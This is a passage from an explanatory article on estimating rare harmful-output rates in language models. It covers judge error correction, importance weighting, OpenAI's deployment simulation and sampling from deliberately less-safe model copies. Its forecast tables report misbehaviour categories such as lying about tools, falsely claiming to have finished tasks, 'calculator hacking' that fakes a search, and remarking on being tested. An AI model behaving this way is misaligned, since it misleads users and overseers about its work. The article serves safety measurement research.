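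Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to avoid false alarms and accepts some misses. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, but the share of violations it caught was also 5 points lower. The human's false-positive rate on that test must have been at least 2.7%, or 27 times the 0.1% assumed above. Test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, which would raise the false-positive rate, but the result still suggests that 0.1% is not a pessimistic assumption.

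Solving the equation for *H* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

*H* = (*M* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the exact *r* and *f*, the correction recovers the true rate of 1.2 per 100,000. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both from replies that people have labelled, and small errors in *f* can change the result greatly. If *f* is really 0.1%, an estimate of 0.09% gives a corrected rate of 11.2 per 100,000, about nine times the true rate, and an estimate of 0.11% gives −8.8 per 100,000.

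Some evaluators replace such impossible results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to judge whether pairs of items from peer reviews are similar. The model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero after correction. That may be acceptable for something common, but it would reduce every harm rate discussed here to zero.

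For the correction to be useful in the running example, the evaluator would have to know *f* to within about a tenth of the harm rate, which would take almost 700 million hand-checked harmless replies. An equally precise direct estimate needs only 8.3 million human labels and no automated judge. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise report the uncorrected figure. To stay under that threshold at the example's harm rate, the judge could wrongly flag at most 1 in 750,000 harmless replies.

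Even at much higher rates, uncertainty about the judge's accuracy can be larger than the effect being measured. In an example from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting for the judge's errors shrank the difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge.

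The correction also requires *r* and *f* to be right for the traffic in question. If the judge makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content, a test set assembled for convenience will give the wrong rates. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people label a random part of the weighted sample and applying the same weights to the judge's mistakes. An evaluator can save labels by reusing one calibration for several chatbots, but according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the Rogan–Gladen correction permits this only if the judge errs equally often on all of them.

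### Rechecking the positives

Having a person reread every reply the judge flags is a cheaper remedy for false alarms. In the split sample of 20,000 labels, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about ten replies in each group. The ten from the top group add 100 false harms to the estimate, and the ten from the rest add 9,900 because each represents 990 replies. But the judge flags only about 31 replies across both groups, including the real harms, so a person can reread them in an hour. Similarly, when a figure jumps unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues first send policy experts the violations that most affect the estimate.

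The reviewer has to be very reliable too. A reviewer who wrongly confirms one in a hundred false alarms leaves a combined false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which still raises the measured rate from 1.2 to 2.2 per 100,000. Requiring several people to agree on each heavily weighted reply adds little work because there are few such replies.

Rechecking cannot recover the harms the judge missed, because nobody rereads the replies it passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge for AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one dataset with real defects. If a judge flags nothing, no reweighting or correction can recover a rate from its output.

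The judge's misses also affect the estimate more in some groups than in others. Missing one harmful reply from the top group lowers the estimate by 10 harms, while missing one from the rest lowers it by 990, which is over eight times the true total for the log. The judge may well be more likely to miss harms in the rest, because the classifier has already given those replies low scores, and a judge built on similar technology may miss the same kinds of harm.

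Suppose the classifier is much worse than the company thinks, and the rest contains 1,200 harms instead of 12. A perfect judge would find none in 10,000 labels about 30% of the time. A judge that recognises half of the harms would find none 55% of the time, so the company would conclude more often than not that its classifier works.

Rereading a sample of replies the judge passed would expose this in principle, but misses are as rare as the harms. If a person rereads 1,000 passed replies from the rest and finds nothing wrong, there could still be 29,700 missed harms. Slipping known harmful replies into the judge's queue takes far less work. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, it catches about 90% of harms of that kind, give or take three points. The result may not hold for kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

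Planted examples could help human reviewers as well. People miss more positives when positives are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this tendency in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where volunteers and professionals label medical images. They kept the true share of positives at 20% and varied the share among the items on which labellers got feedback. They conclude that misses can be reduced by adjusting this share, or by asking labellers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and then recalibrating them.

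Automated labels cost about 95% less than human ones at Pinterest, so a company might instead run its judge over the entire log and use human labels only to check the judge. In the running example, a judge that catches 108 of the 120 harms, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 10,100 of the ten million replies. People could check all the flagged replies, removing any uncertainty about them, and still have about 9,900 labels for the rest. The relative error would still be 92%, compared with 95% for the original split, because it comes entirely from the 12 harms that the judge missed.

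## Can one model's log predict the next model's harm rate?

A developer about to release a new model usually has a log of the previous model's replies, perhaps with a judge's labels. The method from recommender systems would reuse those labels by giving each logged reply an importance weight, the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. The developer can get both probabilities just by running the logged text through the two models.

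In the running example's log of ten million replies, only the 120 or so harmful ones need weights. The successor is half as likely to answer an attack harmfully, so the 100 harmful replies to attacks have an average weight of 0.5. It is ten times as likely to answer a sensitive prompt harmfully, so the ten harmful replies to sensitive prompts have an average weight of 10. The ten harmful replies to everyday prompts have an average weight of 1. The weights add up to about 160. Dividing by ten million gives 1.6 per 100,000 replies, which is the successor's true rate.

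The estimate is therefore right on average, but the individual weights vary enormously, and more so for longer replies.

### Why long replies ruin the weights

A model writes a reply one fragment, or token, at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reply's weight is also a product, with one ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of the logarithms of those ratios.

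Suppose the log-ratios vary independently from token to token, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.1, the new model typically makes each token about 10% more or less likely than the old one did, which is a modest change. Over *T* tokens, the variance of the sum is *Tσ*². Weights must average 1, which forces the average squared weight to be *e*^(*Tσ*²). The effective sample size, as a share of the log, is one divided by that:

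effective sample size / *n* = *e*^(−*Tσ*²)

| Tokens in the reply | Effective share of the log at σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 14% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1 in 485 million |
| 2,000 | 1 in 485 million | practically nothing |

With replies of 500 tokens and σ at 0.1, about 1.3% of the replies carry half of the weight. The usual effective sample size can be misleading for a harm rate, but it is a reasonable guide if the weights of harmful replies vary as much as those of other replies. In that case, for a new model whose rate is still 1.2 per 100,000, the ten million logged replies give about as precise an estimate as 67,000 fresh ones. A sample of that size contains 0.8 harms on average, so the relative error is 111%, compared with 9% for ten million fresh replies. At σ = 0.2, the log gives a less precise estimate than one fresh reply.

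The problem is worse for models that reason before they answer, because the model also samples its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens.

Developers who train models by trial and error know this problem well, because they often train on replies from a slightly earlier version of the model. *VESPO* (2026) explains that small differences at each token multiply, so the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the reply. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls this by an older name, the "curse of the horizon".

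Real log-ratios don't follow a bell curve, and this seems to make the effective sample size smaller than the bell-curve formula implies. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the formula with measurements on single tokens while training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. When the formula implied an effective sample size of 74%, the measured figure had already fallen below 50%.

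### What happened when researchers tried it

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran the most direct test on whole replies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and used Llama 3.3 70B's replies as the log. They then weighted these replies to estimate the average quality of four other set-ups, treating GPT-5's scores as the true quality.

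| New set-up | Effective sample size | After smoothing the weights | Logged replies typical of the new set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, changed instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful replies | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

In the top row, the old and new models are identical, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect it falls short because the commercial interface split the text into tokens differently when scoring it, or did not return the same probabilities each time. A developer with direct access to both models should be able to avoid some of these problems, but "known" propensities for text are evidently less dependable than the ones Netflix records for its artwork.

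Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the smoothed estimates still put pairs of set-ups in the right order only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Generating new replies and scoring those got 94% of pairs right. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage, meaning that the old model seldom wrote the kind of reply that the new one typically writes.

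An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights typically differ from 1 by only about 22%, so the weighted average stays close to the old model's average. Smoothing therefore more or less amounts to assuming that nothing changed. Leaving out the unhelpful set-up, the smoothed estimates had a typical error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the estimates from new replies, but they contained almost no information about which set-up was better.

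The collapse can also occur with outputs other than prose. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) weighted the records of 500 patients to represent a language model's treatment decisions. The effective sample size was about two patients, and one patient had 63% of the total weight.

### Shortcuts, and where weighting still works

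Several training methods make the weights less noisy by defining them differently. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares these methods and finds that the product over the whole reply is unbiased but very noisy, while single-token and length-adjusted weights are steadier but biased. The length adjustment takes the *T*th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens in the reply. For a 500-token reply whose true weight is 148, the adjusted weight is 1.01. Weights this close to 1 would produce an estimate close to the old model's harm rate, even if the new model's rate were very different.

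The same paper has a method that would help in some cases, which is to multiply the ratios only up to the token in question. If a judge could mark where a reply first breaks the policy, the ratios up to that point would be enough for an unbiased estimate of the harm rate. For a violation complete within 100 tokens, the log would then keep 37% of its value at σ = 0.1, instead of 0.7%. The method would help little with a model that reasons at length before it replies.

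Weighting also remains usable when the logged choice is among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates which tool and which style a coaching system should pick at each turn, and ignores the exact wording. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. A developer could use this method to estimate how often an agent would pick a forbidden tool at a given step, but not to determine whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

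Another approach compares replies by meaning instead of exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. It gives more weight to labelled old replies close to the new model's replies, and uses them to correct an automated judge's scores. In tests on human preferences, its estimates of the new model's win rate (the share of comparisons it would win) were off by 0.01 to 0.10. Ordinary weighting was off by 0.26 to 0.41, but a classifier had to estimate its weights because the models' probabilities were unavailable.

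That improves estimates of win rates, but an error of 0.01 is 1,000 per 100,000, more than 800 times the running example's harm rate. The method also assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on replies with similar meanings. This may not hold for harmful content, because two nearly identical sets of instructions can differ in the one detail that makes them work. The method also needs replies from the new model, so it reduces only the number of labels required.

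### Replaying old prompts with the new model

When a harm is visible in the text, a chatbot's developer can run the new model on the old prompts and have a judge read the answers. A company that recommends films can't find out whether someone would have liked a different film without showing it to them, so it has to weight its old records instead.

This is deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026. The replies come from the new model, so the weight's factor for the change of model is 1, however long the replies are. The simulation also sets the factor for the prompt mix to 1, which assumes that people will send the new model the same mix of prompts they sent the old one.

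Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly from recent traffic and have the candidate model reply to each. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and automated judges then count how often each known kind occurs. After the model is released, the same judges label a sample of its real traffic.

The simulation uses the new model only for the last reply, so it misses any effect the new model's earlier replies would have had on the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

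The study covers four deployments, with about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of misaligned behaviour or awareness of being tested. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the most recent release. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4 answering prompts that users had sent to GPT-5.2.

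| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
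| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
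| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

### How good were the forecasts?

Across the 60 combinations of category and release for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the simulation can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, since forecasts that were always three times too low would have a correlation of 1. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors at roughly ten times that.

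A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation was the better method). Based on the figures in the table, the median error for both methods is a factor of about 1.5.

The result depends heavily on a few categories, because the score gives the most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. It did worst on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate hardly changed. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better score.

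Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the lazy forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about. This comparison is a little unfair to the lazy forecast, which must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category chosen that way. Still, the lazy forecast can never predict a change, whereas the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large across the three releases. The simulation was also more accurate than forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts.

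The table uses the second of two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts. The team registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered the second on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Forecasts made this way are slightly weaker evidence than forecasts made before the release. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error turned a small average advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage, and the study deserves credit for reporting the correction.

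The same automated judges, running on GPT-5, labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so agreement between forecast and measurement shows that the simulation predicts what the judges will flag. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies per 100,000 in both samples, a true rate that doubled from 1 to 2 would appear to rise from 11 to 12, and a forecast of "no change" would look accurate. False flags matter little for fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000, but could matter a great deal for extremism, at 4.6.

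### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that release. Weighting GPT-5's logged replies could have caught it only if some of them already contained it. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

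To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment, after release. This splits the error in two:

forecast / measured rate = (rate on old prompts / rate on new prompts) × (rate on new prompts / measured rate)

The simulator supplies both rates on the right-hand side that aren't measured in production. The ratio of the rate on old prompts to the rate on new prompts measures the effect of the change in users' conversations. The other ratio compares simulated with real replies for the same model and traffic, so it measures how far the simulator differs from the real product. If the simulator halves a rate and the old prompts double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

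The simulator caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

Changed prompts caused very little error, which is encouraging because the prompt mix is the part of the weight that nobody knows. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. They also suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, which should resemble the next month's more closely than the longer window they used.

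Weighting prompts can't correct errors in the simulator, but a developer can look for these errors before release by having the old model answer its own old prompts and comparing the result with its known rate. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, while the measured rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. The same adjustment makes other forecasts worse. For example, it lowers the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to 8.0, when the measured rate was 11.4. For the rarest categories, the correction would be based on only a few replies.

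Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files and services that have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions by showing a model a real session and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first, the model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

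Passing that test does not guarantee the right rate of misbehaviour, but the rates were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise simulates how a new agent's runs would unfold instead of weighting the old ones.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations, in place of OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates differed from the measured rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When two models were compared, the one with the lower WildChat rate also had the lower measured rate 63.9% of the time, compared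 with 50% expected from guessing.

An average error of 2.44 is small for conversations that are two to three years old, but some individual errors are much larger. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. If the forecast is 5 per 100,000, the measured rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 55 per 100,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a very common failure from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a model meets a limit of, say, 10 per 100,000.

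The predictions were worst for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. But they give an average error factor of only 3.6 for the misalignment categories, most of which are among the six, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of the difference. Estimates based on WildChat came fairly close to GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking, which is also one of the six.

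The weakness probably arises because WildChat contains few relevant conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. A researcher could use OpenAI's published usage shares to give more weight to topics that have become more popular since WildChat was collected. That might improve the estimates for ordinary chat, but the data would still lack long sessions with tools that WildChat's users never had.

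Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judges read when they look for deception. Hiding the reasoning from the judges raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often in the reasoning.

### The limit on rare failures

OpenAI continues to use deployment simulation. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it among the company's ways of understanding models' behaviour, alongside monitoring during training and internal use.

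Replaying prompts avoids the collapse of the weights, but estimating the rate of a rare harm still takes many replies. OpenAI does not expect the experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the running example's rate, 200,000 simulated replies would produce 2.4 harms on average, with a relative error of 65%. Unlike the operator of a recommender, a developer can generate more replies without waiting for more users, but each new reply also needs a judge.

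For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose oversampling conversations that are more likely to make the model misbehave and then correcting for it, as Pinterest does when it chooses which content to label. They have not tested this. To do it well, the developer must guess which conversations will make the new model fail, and the old model's failures can be a poor guide, as they were for the hypothetical team that spent nearly all its labels on attacks. Even a good guess would miss a failure that depends on a new ability and that no old conversation triggers.

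## Can reweighting reach harms too rare to appear in a log?

If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in a million tries, a developer who samples from it directly will need about a million replies to see a harmful one. Importance sampling can need far fewer. The developer draws replies from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to harm, then weights each reply so that the sample represents the original model.

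### Drawing replies from a more harmful copy

Fix a prompt *x*. Write π(*a*|*x*) for the real model's probability of giving reply *a*, and π₀(*a*|*x*) for the altered copy's. With *y* equal to 1 if the judge labels a reply harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the per-prompt harm probability from *k* replies is

*ĥ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *y* · π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)

This is the same formula used to evaluate a new recommender policy, with the altered copy as the old policy. The developer can again compute both probabilities exactly, so no hidden cause can bias the estimate. Overlap still requires the copy to have some chance of writing every harmful reply that the real model might write.

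An everyday prompt from the running example has a harm probability of 1 in a million. If the copy answers it harmfully half the time and makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, 500,000, each harmful reply has a weight of 1/500,000. A sample of 100 replies contains about 50 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 1 in a million with a relative error of 10%. Direct sampling from the real model would need 100 million replies for the same precision.

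### How much it saved in practice

That millionfold reduction is the ideal. In practice, Angell and colleagues matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five open models for which 10,000 replies had exposed far more failures than one.

For each model, they made a copy that refuses less often, and used a tenth of the requests to find the version with the most stable weights. Two of the settings they adjusted keep the copy closer to the real model. One mixes some of the real model's probabilities into the copy's at each token, which limits how large that token's ratio can get. The other switches to the real model after the first part of the reply, so every later ratio is exactly 1, which helps keep the weights stable in long replies.

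The team then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request with estimates from 10,000 direct ones, and most agreed closely. Only 500 weighted replies were enough to estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless-looking questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

The test cannot check estimates for the rarest harms, because a set of 10,000 direct replies is too small to measure a probability below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests that drew no harmful direct reply. For one request to Phi-4, one of the five models, the weighted estimate was 5 in a trillion, which the experiment cannot check. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

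Weighting doesn't remove the judge's false alarms either. In the ideal example, the copy's harmless replies have an average weight of about 2, a million times the weight of its harmful ones. One false alarm among the 100 replies would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 50, so rereading the flagged replies is essential here.

### When the copy does the wrong kind of harm

An altered copy can produce harmful replies often and still be a poor guide to the real model's harmful replies. Suppose that, for a prompt about a medicine, nine-tenths of the real model's harmful replies state a wrong dose and the rest encourage misuse. The copy encourages misuse in half of its replies but states a wrong dose in only 1 in 100,000, because the alteration made it more compliant without making it more error-prone.

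Each reply that encourages misuse has a weight of 1 in 5 million, and each wrong dose has a weight of 0.09. In 99 out of 100 samples of 1,000 replies, no wrong dose appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the true figure. Most of the remaining samples contain one wrong dose and give an estimate about 90 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

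relative variance = (1/*k*) · [ (1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r* ]

*r* is the share of the copy's replies that are harmful. *D*, the chi-square divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the relative frequencies of their possible harmful replies, and it is zero if those frequencies are identical. In the medicine example, the first part is 1 and the second is about 81,000. Altering the copy more strongly raises *r*, but it can also raise *D*.

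Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can't rule out a large *D*. Most samples don't include the wrong doses that cause nearly all of *D*, just as the hypothetical team's 10,000 labels usually didn't include harmful replies to sensitive prompts.

The estimate from this flawed copy still has about one-twelfth the variance of direct sampling, so it looks precise, but it is usually ten times too low. A direct sample of 1,000 replies would almost certainly contain no harm, and the 3/*n* rule would then give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, which is loose but correct. Repeating the exercise with a copy altered in a different way provides a partial check. If the second estimate is much higher, the first copy has probably missed a kind of harm.

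### Newer ways to find rare replies

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to build and tune their copies, and such examples are scarce when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues train a copy without these examples, using a stand-in score that changes smoothly and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They also penalise the copy for drifting from the real model. The penalty gets stronger when the observed weights become too uneven.

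They tested this mainly on a deliberately simple event, a chosen token appearing anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. They could accurately calculate the true probability from the model's next-token probabilities, even for events as rare as 1 in a billion, which makes this the best-verified test of importance sampling over replies at such low rates. For tokens that GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, produces between once in 10 million and once in 100 million replies, 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability when using about 1,100 weighted replies, compared with the roughly 92 million that direct sampling would have needed.

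The method needs a separately trained copy of the model for each event, which wastes compute on more common events. When the event was three given words appearing in order, the method used 59 times as much compute as direct sampling at a probability of 1 in 390. The two used equal compute at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. At about 1 in 800,000, direct sampling used 35 times as much.

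A harmful reply is much harder to target than a token. The stand-in score has to be high for every important way of doing harm, because training will tend to miss those with low scores, and the penalty cannot recover them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the real model rather than an altered copy. The model starts many replies at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copies the ones that seem more likely to and drops some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

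Suppose 1,000 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.001, and ten look more likely than the rest to become harmful. The method might continue 500 copies of those ten, which split their total weight of 0.01 into 0.00002 each, and 500 of the rest, which share 0.99. If five of the first 500 end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. Grouping the replies badly makes the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it.

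One story prompt drew a toxic continuation from a tiny model 1.24 times in 100,000. On that prompt, the best grouping needed about half as many replies as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its opening words. Liu and colleagues found that averages over 40 runs were off from the true rate by 1% to 4% with their better groupings and by 35% with Angell and colleagues' method. But the spread between runs suggests that chance alone would typically move such averages by at least 25%, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

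They also compared the two methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and their method's estimates were again closer. Those harms occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies, often enough to measure directly. In two of the three categories, the altered copy produced harm less often than the real model, so the comparison barely tested how the methods perform with a well-made copy.

The clearest advantage of Liu and colleagues' method is that its samples stay useful if the company widens its definition of harm. In one test, a looser threshold raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates that reused the old samples were within about 1% of the new rate with one of Liu and colleagues' groupings, but 58% too low with Angell and colleagues' method, whose copy had been tuned to the narrower definition.

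*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies even rarer replies, using 8 million generations to reach an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. No independent measurement exists at that frequency. Its method changes replies step by step, guided by a score. Yang and colleagues ran this method on their token events with a slightly larger computing budget than they gave their own, and it found no instance of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

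Interpolation between models fits a trend instead of reweighting. It blends the real model with a less safe copy in varying proportions and measures how often each blend does harm. Suppose a half-and-half blend complies with a request 1 time in 10, a blend with 60% of the real model 1 time in 100, and a blend with 70% 1 time in 1,000. Continuing the trend gives 1 in a million for the real model alone. In tests on a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line, but no theorem guarantees this. The method also has the same weakness as in the medicine example. If the less safe copy never states wrong doses, the trend will mostly reflect the decline in misuse, and the extrapolated rate will be wrong.

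### Rare prompts instead of rare replies

This line of work began by reweighting prompts. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated how often a random prompt makes a model produce a chosen token. They studied models that always choose the most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. Their importance sampling draws prompts from a new distribution that favours the token, then weights each prompt by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

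The experiments used three tiny models and eight kinds of artificial prompt, such as random strings of English words. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both beat direct sampling.

Importance sampling estimates a probability of zero if the search never finds a prompt that produces the harmful output. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

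In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) try to avoid zero estimates by searching over the model's internal states instead of text. They break the rare event into stages, so a 1 in 100 million chance might become eight stages with a 1 in 10 chance each. This requires a statistical description of the internal states that ordinary prompts produce, and any error in that description biases the result.

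When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on two of three small models and nearly tied it on the third. The existing method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might well prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

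The table compares what these methods need and what they gained. "Direct" means sampling from the unaltered model or the original prompts.

| Method (2026) | What it needs | Main test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | Model internals and examples of the harm | Harmful requests, five open models | 10–20 times fewer replies than direct |
| Interpolation between models (May) | A less safe copy and a steady trend | Harmful requests, one 4-billion-parameter model | Up to 30 times fewer replies than direct, for sorting requests by whether they ever succeed |
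| Activation-space sampling (July) | Model internals and a description of typical internal states | Single tokens, models of one to four layers | Fewer zero estimates than searching over text |
| Iterative unalignment (September) | Model internals, a smooth stand-in score and training for each event | Chosen tokens, GPT-2 Small | Over 800 times less computation than direct for the rarest events, including training |
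| Weighted ensemble (October) | Model internals and a harm score | Toxic stories, a 33-million-parameter model | About 2 times fewer replies than direct on one prompt |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the events differ in rarity and the 30-fold figure measures sorting, which is easier than estimating a rate. The sampling over prompts also requires knowing the probability of each prompt. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they had designed the distribution, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular paragraph.

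### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

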